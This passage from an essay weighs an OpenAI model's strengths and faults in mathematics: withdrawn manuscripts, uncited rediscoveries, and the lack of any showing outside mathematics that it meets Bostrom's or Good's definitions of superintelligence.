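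The model has weak points even within mathematics. According to Maier, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which had a formal proof, in October after a sign error came to light. Xie lists rediscovering known results without citation as a recurring pattern in the collection, and OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer writing. The overlooked circuit bound suggests that the model still depends partly on human readers to recognise which results matter, something great mathematicians are usually good at. However, these are the faults of a very strong mathematician who writes carelessly, and they would not change the grade much.

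Both Bostrom's and Good's definitions would require a demonstration outside mathematics, which the model lacks. Mathematics is a larger part of intellectual life than the search for short schemes, but it is still a small part. People also run companies, raise children, design experiments, negotiate treaties and write novels, and OpenAI has published nothing to show that this model does any of these things better than the best humans, or even as well.

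The people most impressed by the mathematics do not claim otherwise. Patel forecasts that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, which implies that it had not done so in November 2026. Aaronson hopes that the singularity will "merely" be one for people who work on hard mathematical problems.
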